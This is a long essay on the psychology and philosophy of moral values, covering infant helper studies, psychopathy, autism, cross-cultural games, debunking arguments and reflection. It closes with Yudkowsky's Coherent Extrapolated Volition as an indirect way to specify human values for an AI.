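In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet trying and failing to climb a hill. One puppet then pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. Offered both, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The psychologists concluded that people evaluate one another from a very early age, without having to learn to.

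The climber also bounced after reaching the top, and *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argued that babies may simply like whichever puppet they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the babies' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble replicating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

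The largest test so far is ManyBabies 4, reported by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a control version, where the puppets pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Even if only 300 babies saw the social version, the margin of error would be less than six percentage points, which rules out anything close to the 93 per cent reported in 2007.

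McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, find this result hard to interpret. Because all the laboratories used the same method, the preference might be absent or the hill videos might be a poor way to reveal it. The pandemic might also have affected the babies in some unknown way. Large studies can detect infant preferences, though. The same consortium confirmed in 67 laboratories that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them.

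*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants and found that 64 per cent preferred the character who helped, comforted or shared fairly. The analysis detected no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. On average, each result came from only about 22 infants. In a study of 16 infants, at least 13 have to choose the helper for the result to be statistically significant, which would happen only about 12 per cent of the time if the true rate were 64 per cent. So either the true rate was much higher in the early experiments, or their significant results were partly due to luck.

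Some newer experiments have found strong preferences by measuring where babies look. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a bear that kept losing its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball and another always ran off with it, and 22 of the babies then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. However, the preference became doubtful when one rabbit behaved out of character in one of five shows. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and they didn't seem to notice the change in behaviour. Another group, which saw the odd act first, showed no preference.

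In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old infants two videos side by side, in which one ball seemed to help or hinder another on a slope. The newborns watched the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. A second group of 18 gave almost the same result. When the pushed ball was lifeless, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. Newborns have had very little time to learn about kindness, so if the result holds up in larger samples, it will be good evidence that some social preference is innate.

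It would still be unclear what the preference is for. Geraci and colleagues found an effect of much the same size when one ball approached another instead of avoiding it, and they leave open whether such responses are moral. Babies may like to see one thing join in with another's movement. Older babies may also be working out who is fond of whom. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that in several earlier experiments, a baby could have thought one puppet liked the other without thinking either was nice or mean. Even a real preference for helpers might be prudent rather than moral, since a helpful companion is useful to a baby.

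Experience also seems to matter within the first year or so. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which babies of 12 to 15 months with a sibling expected fair sharing more strongly than those without. Liking helpers also falls far short of having a morality. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) observe in *Moral Development* that infants hit, bite and kick their caregivers, and typically grow into children who condemn most violence. The baby studies are compatible with an innate attraction to friendly behaviour, which would take very little information to describe, but they give almost no support to innate rules about property, loyalty or side effects.

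### Psychopathy and reduced concern

Another way to learn what a generator contains is to study people in whom one part of it works differently. People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and feel little guilt or concern for others, but they usually have no obvious difficulty working out what other people think. Psychologists generally diagnose it with Robert Hare's twenty-item checklist. If concern for others produces moral judgments, psychopaths' judgments should be badly distorted.

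Most people, including young children, say that hitting someone would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British secure hospitals and reported that the psychopaths did not make this distinction. Oddly, they said that both kinds of act would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed.

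Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores identified those acts about as well as the other prisoners did. In a Dutch study by Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010), 14 psychopathic offenders judged trolley-type dilemmas in much the same way as other offenders and healthy volunteers. A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathy was associated with unusual moral judgments, but the correlations were below 0.2, so it accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation.

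Psychopaths therefore seem able to make ordinary moral judgments without much of the usual concern for others. This counts against any theory that a person must feel for the victim to judge an act wrong. It counts much less against the claim that concern originally produced the norms, because psychopaths grow up among people who feel concern and can learn the norms from them. Nobody has observed a society made up entirely of psychopaths, and there is little reason to think its members would invent a rule against cruelty to strangers. A description of a psychopath's moral judgments could perhaps omit his lack of concern, but a description of what he wants or does would have to include it.

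Psychologists also dispute whether psychopathy removes one capacity and fully spares the other. The checklist counts impulsiveness and criminal history as well as coldness. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathic prisoners could take another person's point of view when the task required it but did so less automatically than others. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders videos of hands being hurt or caressed. Their brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. So they may have the capacity for concern but seldom use it.

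### Autism and difficulty with mentalizing

Many autistic people care a great deal about others but find it hard to work out what they are thinking. They don't have trouble with moral judgment in general, which suggests that it doesn't require fluent mentalizing. Blair (1996) found that autistic children distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, including children who failed standard false-belief tests. Alan Leslie and colleagues (2006) found that autistic children could also tell a real victim from a "cry baby", a child who cries unreasonably, such as over not getting another child's biscuit as well as their own.

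Some groups of people judge differently when a verdict depends on what somebody believed. Suppose a woman serves a friend a peanut sauce, not knowing about his allergy, and he falls ill. Another woman serves the sauce to harm a guest she believes is allergic, but he isn't. Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) gave stories with this structure to a small group of autistic adults who had passed a false-belief test. Other adults judged the accidents less wrong than the failed attempts, but the autistic group did not reliably distinguish them, mainly because they judged accidents more harshly. In a study by Liane Young and colleagues (2012), psychopathic offenders showed the opposite tendency, judging accidental harm more acceptable than other prisoners did.

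One could summarise these results by writing the blame B for an act as

$$B = w_I I + w_H H$$

where I is how bad the intention was, H is how bad the outcome was, and the w's are the weights a person gives to them. Psychopathy would then lower the weight on harm, and autism would make it harder to use the information about intention. With I = 0 and H = 10, someone with w_H = 0.3 gives an accident 3 units of blame, and someone with w_H = 0.1 gives it 1. The formula is only a sketch, but it shows how people can share a procedure and still give different verdicts because a number in it differs.

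The autism findings are disputed as well. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau (2019) argue that the evidence for a general mentalizing deficit is poor and that many of the classic results have failed to replicate. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, thinks the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. Some researchers attribute unusual moral judgments partly to alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which is common in autism but separate from it.

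In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued more broadly that autistic people often reach moral views by thinking explicitly about reasons and consistency, so a person can care about acting rightly without readily sensing what others feel. If she is right, people can reach much the same moral content in different ways, perhaps because that content is already available in the surrounding culture.

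### Games in fifteen small societies

Surveys of 60 and then 256 societies found that people in most places approve of most of Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, but approval of sharing is a poor measure of how much people share. In the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, often worth a day's wages or more, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything.

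Students in industrial countries usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money. In the small societies, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused even very low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half the money, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

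Low offers in the ultimatum game can reflect what responders will accept rather than a different sense of fairness. If everyone accepts 50 out of 100 but only 60 per cent accept 20, a player who wants as much money as possible can expect to keep 50 by offering 50 and 48 by offering 20. If 95 per cent accept 20, offering 20 brings an expected 76. The same motive can therefore lead players to offer half in one village and a fifth in another. But this can't explain Lamalera, where average offers were higher than most responders would have demanded.

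In the first report, how much a society's people gained from working with non-relatives and how much they bought and sold in markets together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. That figure is uncertain because the report covered only 15 societies. A second round of studies, in 15 populations, again found fairer offers where people bought more of their food, and found more willingness to punish unfairness in larger communities. People also seemed to interpret the games through institutions they knew. When the Orma of Kenya played a game about contributing to a common fund, they named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. These results suggest that people are born with some readiness to share and to punish, and that they learn from daily life how much of each is normal.

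### What people meant, and what they list

In a study by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), 322 people in ten societies judged stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and forbidden food. Two of the societies were Western, in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine, and the other eight were small-scale. In some versions the person in the story acted on purpose, and in others by accident or mistake. People in Los Angeles and Ukraine judged deliberate acts much more severely than unintended ones. Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji considered deliberate and accidental harms about equally bad. People in every society took some account of intentions or excuses, but the societies differed in which ones counted and for which wrongs.

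The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* notes that some scholars regard the weight people give to intentions relative to outcomes as a major way in which cultures differ. This is awkward for Mikhail, whose moral grammar starts with inferring what the agent intended. He can reply that people everywhere infer intentions but in some cultures learn to disregard them. Work on Yasawa, where people consider it improper to speculate about what is in others' minds, supports him to some extent. Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawans normally judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, but reversed this after an exercise that made them think about thoughts instead of actions. A few minutes of exercise can't have created the capacity to consider intentions, so they must have had it already, and the weight they normally gave to intentions was cultural.

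Such studies decide in advance which wrongs to ask about. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2018) instead asked more than 600 people at eight field sites, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in Siberia, to list what makes a person good or bad. In studies of this kind, an item mentioned in position k on a list of n items gets the score

$$s = \frac{n + 1 - k}{n}$$

so theft scores 0.8 if it comes second on a list of five, and zero if somebody leaves it out. The average over everyone at a site shows what comes to mind there first. At all the sites, the lists were overwhelmingly about how people treat one another, with items such as generosity, honesty, violence and theft. Local troubles also appeared, such as drinking.

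The same people then played a game in which they secretly chose one of two cups for each coin and rolled a die to decide whether to follow their choice, so they could cheat undetected. People whose lists mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more inclined to follow the rules. People in very different places describe a good person in similar terms, but these descriptions only weakly predict behaviour. They are also so general that a Hadza forager and a Siberian herder who both say "generous" may have quite different ideas about who should get the meat.

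### Slavery and the generator

Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history, and today no state permits it. In 1688 a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against it that appealed to the rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. Other Quakers set the protest aside. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. In 1833, 145 years or about six generations after the protest, it passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire.

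Genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the change in opinion about slavery. Even if a gene variant that made people hate slavery gave its carriers 10 per cent more surviving children in every generation, its frequency would have risen only from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. There is also direct evidence that the older generator could produce the judgment that slavery is wrong. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reported that some of his contemporaries thought it contrary to nature, and enslaved people had objected all along. A survey of moral opinion in ancient Athens that left out enslaved people would have exaggerated how much opinion later changed.

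Many inputs did change. In 1788 campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed people packed in rows, and in 1789 Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement. Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Economic interests may have shifted too. Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery once it had become less profitable, but Seymour Drescher replied that the slave colonies were still thriving when the campaign began.

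Much of the old morality survived the abolition of slavery. The British government paid slave owners £20 million for lost property and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Curry would recognise respect for property both before and after abolition, and Schein and Gray would say that more people had come to see the enslaved as victims. That fits the view that people kept a stable set of moral concerns and received new information about whom they applied to. However, nobody predicted abolition from those concerns, which had coexisted with slavery for thousands of years.

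The generator itself stayed the same if it is defined as genetically inherited drives and abilities, but part of it may have changed if it also includes culturally inherited ways of thinking, such as Heyes's gadget or the habit of asking whether a rule could be justified to everyone. Counting those ways of thinking as inputs instead would not shorten the description as a whole.

### Machery on the invention of morality

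The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that the category of morality is a product of history. He accepts that people in every society have norms, get angry when others break them, and probably evolved to do so. But he denies that people everywhere distinguish moral norms from others, such as rules of etiquette or religion. He thinks some societies learned to make this distinction.

Part of his evidence is that, as far as linguists know, every language can express "good", "bad" and something like "ought", but many have no ready translation of "moral". He also draws on doubts about the task Blair used. Psychologists had thought that wrongs involving harm always seem serious, universal and independent of authority, and that breaches of convention seem none of these. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Almost nobody thought this acceptable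 today, but about half thought it had been acceptable three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal. In other studies, people in India and Brazil treated some breaches of custom about food or dress as universally wrong. If the supposed marks of morality don't always occur together, they don't define a natural category.

The missing word alone is weak evidence, because people can draw distinctions they have no name for, as speakers do with parts of grammar. The studies of whipping and food are better evidence because they concern how people judge. A defender of innate morality could still claim that a narrower group of norms, perhaps those against unprovoked harm, has a special origin. Curry avoids the problem by defining morality as whatever solves problems of cooperation, but this makes his finding that morality is about cooperation partly true by definition.

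If Machery is right, a generating description should explain norms in general, and the distinction between moral and other norms belongs in the description of particular cultures. This may make the generating description simpler, because it needs no innate test for what counts as moral. But a theory that explains only the norms modern Westerners call moral would be explaining a category that is a product of history.

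### Broad headings and local details

The more general a heading is, the more societies agree on it. Almost everyone disapproves of killing, but as Heyes notes, societies vary widely in how much violence they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders. Figures that Curry and colleagues collected from earlier surveys show the same pattern for loyalty and revenge. The last column gives the average number of bits needed to state one society's answer, calculated with the formula for yes-or-no questions.

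| Norm | Societies | Share | Bits per society |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate loyalty to the local community | 77 of 83 | 93 per cent | 0.37 |
| At least moderate loyalty to the wider society | 60 of 84 | 71 per cent | 0.86 |
| Taking revenge is prescribed | 48 of 80 | 60 per cent | 0.97 |
| Middling or high loyalty within the ethnic group | 45 of 86 | 52 per cent | 1.00 |

The surveys used different scales, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, it takes almost no information to state that "people value loyalty to their group" for humanity as a whole, while specifying which group takes almost as much as recording a coin toss. Both sides in the argument about human nature can therefore cite the same data, depending on whether they look at general values or at the specifics of each value.

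A full description has to state the headings only once, but it has to state the details separately for each society. Suppose there are seven headings, each with twenty yes-or-no details on which societies split evenly, such as whether a man must avenge his cousin. If the details are independent, describing each society takes 140 bits, and describing 256 societies takes 35,840. If ten yes-or-no facts about how a society lives determined all its details, the total would fall to 2,560 bits, plus the rules connecting the facts to the details, which would be stated only once.

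Henrich's games suggest that some details do follow from such facts. Under the usual statistical assumptions, explaining 68 per cent of the variation in offers saves

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.82$$

bits per society, provided that the facts about markets and shared work come free as inputs. Offers in a game are a single detail, though. Nobody has measured enough details in enough societies to know how many of the rest could be worked out in the same way, and how many are like the side of the road on which people drive.

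## Whether reflection makes values simpler

People who think about where their attitudes came from sometimes give them up, so the values they would keep after long reflection might be simpler than their current ones. Some critics of the complexity of value make a similar argument. Yudkowsky's evolutionary story explains why people have so many separate desires, but these critics count a desire as a value only if the person would endorse it in reflective equilibrium. They regard the rest as mere behaviour. On this view, a description of people's values could be short even if a description of everything they want and do was very long.

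Suppose a woman gets bored easily and often wishes she didn't. She dislikes the idea of a future in which everyone happily repeats the same day, but the only reason she can find is a distaste for things that look too easy. She suspects she has this distaste because she wants to look like somebody who enjoys a challenge, which seems a poor foundation for a value. The critics think boredom was never one of her values unless she had a reason to make it one, so she doesn't need a reason to reject it. This standard is very demanding, because few people could give a further reason for valuing pleasure either.

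*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* gives an example of how reflection simplifies values. Bob recommends a longer sentence for a homeless man who stole $1,000 than for a rich man who stole $1 million. He has forgotten his first answer by the time he gives the second. Describing his tendencies would take a long equation with terms for the thief's wealth, the amount stolen and perhaps how hungry Bob was. If Bob sees both answers together, he will probably correct them so that the larger theft gets the longer sentence, and the equation can then have fewer terms.

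But Bob has only removed a prejudice, and he may still care about property, mercy and what people deserve. Reflection can also make the description of a person's values longer. Someone who believes people must always keep their promises may think of a case where breaking one saves a life, and add an exception.

### Values that defend themselves

Defenders of complexity think that people would refuse to give up many of their values, including the desire for varied experiences, because they would judge the change by the values they have now. A mother, for example, would refuse a pill that made her care about her daughter no more than about any other child, because she cares about her daughter now and expects that the pill would lead her to neglect the girl.

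The critics answer that a belief can also give its holder reasons not to abandon it. A conspiracy theorist may treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, but that is no reason to keep the theory. The comparison is fair if there is a truth about what matters that the mother could be getting wrong. If there isn't, her refusal is good evidence of what she values.

Defenders add that protecting loved ones is hardly more arbitrary than the choices a hedonist must make to turn "maximise pleasure" into a precise instruction. The hedonist must decide how to count copies, whether to use totals or averages, and how to compare infinitely large worlds, where adding one more happy person doesn't raise the total. Utilitarians have discussed such problems for decades without producing a theory that anyone could program. The critics reply that until recently nobody had much reason to try. A finished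 version of hedonism might still be far shorter than a description of everything people now desire.

The outcome of reflection may also depend on where a person starts. Someone who strongly prefers simple principles will be quick to discard whatever doesn't fit them, while someone who worries about losing something important will be slow to. Both could reflect carefully and consistently and still end up with very different values. The critics could therefore be right about their own values but wrong about most other people's.

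Reflection may also change what people approve of more than what they enjoy. A man could conclude that only relieving suffering matters morally and still love football. If enjoying football is part of a good life, reflection has hardly shortened his full list of values.

### Debunking evolved intuitions

Some utilitarians have a more specific reason to expect a simple result. They use debunking arguments, which challenge a belief by explaining where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual form. If a person's belief is explained by a process that does not track the truth, the person isn't justified in holding it. For instance, a woman who learned that she had chosen her opinion by tossing a coin should stop relying on it, even though it could still be true.

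Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), applies this reasoning to trolley problems. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He thinks people therefore evolved a strong emotional reaction against pushing a man off a footbridge, but none against throwing a switch. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. But he keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he calls a rational intuition and doesn't think evolution explains.

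de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use a similar argument on a problem that troubled Sidgwick. He found it equally reasonable to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's, and could not see how to choose when the two conflicted. They argue that evolution can explain people's bias towards themselves and their families but not the principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one person's good matters no more than another's. If reflection removed every belief that evolution explains, the whole of common-sense morality might shrink to this one principle.

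It is hard to stop the argument there. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that creatures who saw danger as a reason to do something would have run off cliffs, and creatures who saw kinship as a reason for harm would have attacked their young. She thinks natural selection has deeply influenced human values in general, including the beliefs that survival is good and that kindness should be returned. Anyone who holds that moral truths are independent of human attitudes must then explain why evolution would have led people towards those truths. Street thinks they can't, and concludes that there are no such independent truths, but not that nothing matters.

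Universal benevolence also depends on beliefs that evolution explains very well. It requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so it gives no guidance without some further belief, such as that pain is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this belief is among the easiest to debunk, since animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants.

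Extending a debunked concern to more people doesn't justify it. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic could tell him that his backyard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if the evolutionary origin of people's concern for their families discredits it, it is unclear why the same concern would be justified when it covers everyone.

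Even impartial concern may have an evolutionary explanation. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, suggests that our ancestors could have evolved a fairly indiscriminate sympathy because nearly everyone they met belonged to their own small group. He doesn't think such an explanation is enough to debunk a belief. People have learned to do ten-dimensional mathematics by training abilities that evolved for other purposes, and they may have trained their moral abilities too. But if this defence protects universal benevolence, it also protects the belief that parents owe more to their own children.

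Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that evolution seems to favour a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives. Pure egoism is therefore about as hard to explain by evolution as pure impartiality, so the debunking argument alone gives no reason to prefer either. Crisp now leans towards impartiality for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice themselves for others and give their own interests no special weight. He finds the first group less rational. He claims only that producing more happiness is better when other things are equal, which is compatible with separate principles about rights or desert.

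Debunking is therefore an unreliable way to reach simple values. If it removes only partiality, it leaves universal benevolence and an account of well-being, and that account might be long. If it removes everything, the description is short only because no values are left to describe. And as Kahane points out, the argument has no force against people who think that values come from human attitudes, because on their view an attitude's evolutionary origin doesn't make it a mistake. They could keep all their evolved concerns, however complicated those are.

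### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, thought that moral reasoning develops towards a few general principles. From the 1950s, he asked boys about dilemmas such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and that he can't afford. He classified their reasons into six stages. A child at the first stage worries about punishment, and at the second about what he will get in return. People at the third stage want those around them to see them as good, and at the fourth they want to maintain law and order. People at the fifth stage appeal to rights and a social contract, and at the sixth to principles that a person could accept from anybody's position.

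Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) followed 58 boys for twenty years and found that they moved through Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning in order, without skipping any. But almost nobody reached the sixth stage, which came closest to deriving morality from a single principle, and Kohlberg's team eventually dropped it from their scoring manual.

In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. Kohlberg's early stages appeared nearly everywhere, but reasoning at the fifth stage was absent from the traditional village and tribal societies in the review. Snarey thought the scoring system was partly to blame, because it was better suited to scoring the principles of Western liberal philosophers than, for example, the collective ideals of an Israeli kibbutz. The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that sophisticated Hindu reasoning about duty and rebirth could get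 a low score because the scoring manual didn't cover its premises. So the higher stages may partly measure how closely people's reasoning matches one tradition's idea of a good argument.

The stages also classify reasons rather than conclusions, so two people at the fifth stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. Even if everyone's reasoning developed in the same order, their values would not necessarily become more alike or fewer.

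### What careful thinkers conclude

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 31 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which also recognises duties and rights, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics. Philosophers have practised moral reflection more than almost anyone, so if careful reflection reliably led to one simple principle, they would probably agree more than this.

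Philosophers agreed much more about Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that would give a person any experiences they liked. About 77 per cent would not enter it, which suggests that most of them value something besides pleasant experience. However, Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who suggests that this agreement is partly a selection effect, because many undergraduates are unconvinced by the example and few of them go on to become philosophers.

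Philosophers' judgments also depend on the order in which they read about cases. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities to judge pairs of cases like the switch and the footbridge. People who read about the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the principle of double effect.

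In a 2015 follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of each case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issues reduced the effect. A person who wants to treat the switch and the push alike can accept both or reject both. Both positions are consistent and about equally simple, so a desire for consistency doesn't determine which one the person will reach.

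The evidence that reasoning favours impartial benevolence is also weaker than Singer hoped. He relied on early results by Joshua Greene in which people who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that this delay came largely from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the act. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people to answer once under time pressure while remembering a visual pattern, and then again after reflection. Most of those who chose to save the greater number after reflection had already chosen to do so under time pressure.

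### Arguments and group discussion

Some kinds of reflection push people in particular directions. Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some of whom first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. Those participants then made more choices that benefited the greater number, including when they decided which charity would receive a real donation. But the exercise already treats everyone impartially, because it gives each person an equal chance of being anyone, so it is hardly surprising that it encourages impartial answers. Imagining oneself as the victim's father might well have the opposite effect.

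Group discussion can change people's moral judgments temporarily. Anita Keshmirian and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, and then alone again. In face-to-face groups, people were more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good than they had been alone. When they answered alone again, they were less willing than the group had been. If the researchers had stopped after the discussion, they would have drawn a different conclusion about what these people thought on reflection.

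Some arguments change behaviour outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students to read and discuss philosophy about either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also collected 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among sizeable purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

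The students who changed their minds may have simplified their values by removing an exception for farm animals from a general objection to cruelty, or they may have added a new concern about farming to their existing ones. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities. The students also had only one fifty-minute discussion, and nobody has observed anything like the long reflection that the critics of complexity have in mind.

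### Pointing to what people would want

If nobody knows where reflection leads, one could tell a machine to find out. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as a goal for a powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

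Yudkowsky extends this idea to people's moral opinions. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants on reflection. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown closer to the people they wished to be and had developed together. It would act where their wishes agreed, giving more weight to firm wishes than to confused ones.

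This is an indirect specification, which describes how to find out what people value instead of stating what they value. Yudkowsky's central sentence has about 50 words and would take up some 340 bytes, a third the size of the specification he later imagined for human values themselves. But the sentence is short because it refers to people without describing them, just as "the contents of the British Library" refers to the books without reproducing their text. A machine that knew nothing about people could not use it. A full description of any generator has to include its inputs, which here are people.

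By the earlier estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses, storing a single brain would take 12.5 terabytes. Most of that presumably has nothing to do with values, but somebody would have to know which parts matter before leaving the rest out. Yudkowsky says that living people "carry the seed complexity", and he thinks human psychology has hundreds of drives. So his proposal, which only saves programmers from having to write values down, is consistent with his view that values are complex.

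The procedure is also longer than the sentence that describes it. Yudkowsky jokes that the same name could apply to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. A real procedure would have to specify how to predict a wiser Fred, how far to continue, and whether to include infants or chimpanzees. Yudkowsky would start with living human beings and let their combined wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees later, so chimpanzees would have no say in that decision.

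The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) asks which experiences should count as legitimate reflection. Reading moral philosophy presumably counts and brain damage doesn't, but stirring music, sermons and psychedelic mushrooms are harder to classify. The order of the arguments may also matter. Twenty arguments can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so specifying one adds only about 61 bits to the description, but it could greatly change the values that result.

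In the extreme case, a reflection procedure can contain all the moral content. For example, "adopt view X" is a procedure for revising one's opinions, and it reliably produces view X. Most people would not count it as reflection, but they need some standard to exclude it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the related worry that if moral truth is defined as whatever an inquiry finally concludes, too little seems to constrain the inquiry.

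Even a sensible-looking rule for reflection can favour one outcome. For example, philosophers often suggest beginning with only the judgments a person holds confidently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who still feels some attraction to equality. If the procedure discards that attraction because it is hesitant, it may remove the judgment that could have corrected the others.

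Yudkowsky hopes that people's own wishes can settle such questions, because his procedure would also determine how they want it to work and could rewrite itself accordingly. It would still need an initial version, chosen by the programmers, to determine those wishes. He acknowledges that different reasonable initial versions might lead to the same final version or to several, and that the programmers' choice could make a huge difference.

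One could instead try many starting points and see which values most often survive, but somebody would have to choose the starting points, and that choice could change the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that among all possible minds, those that want more suffering might be about as common as those that want less. Most minds that evolved in societies would probably want less, because groups whose members hurt one another tend to do badly.
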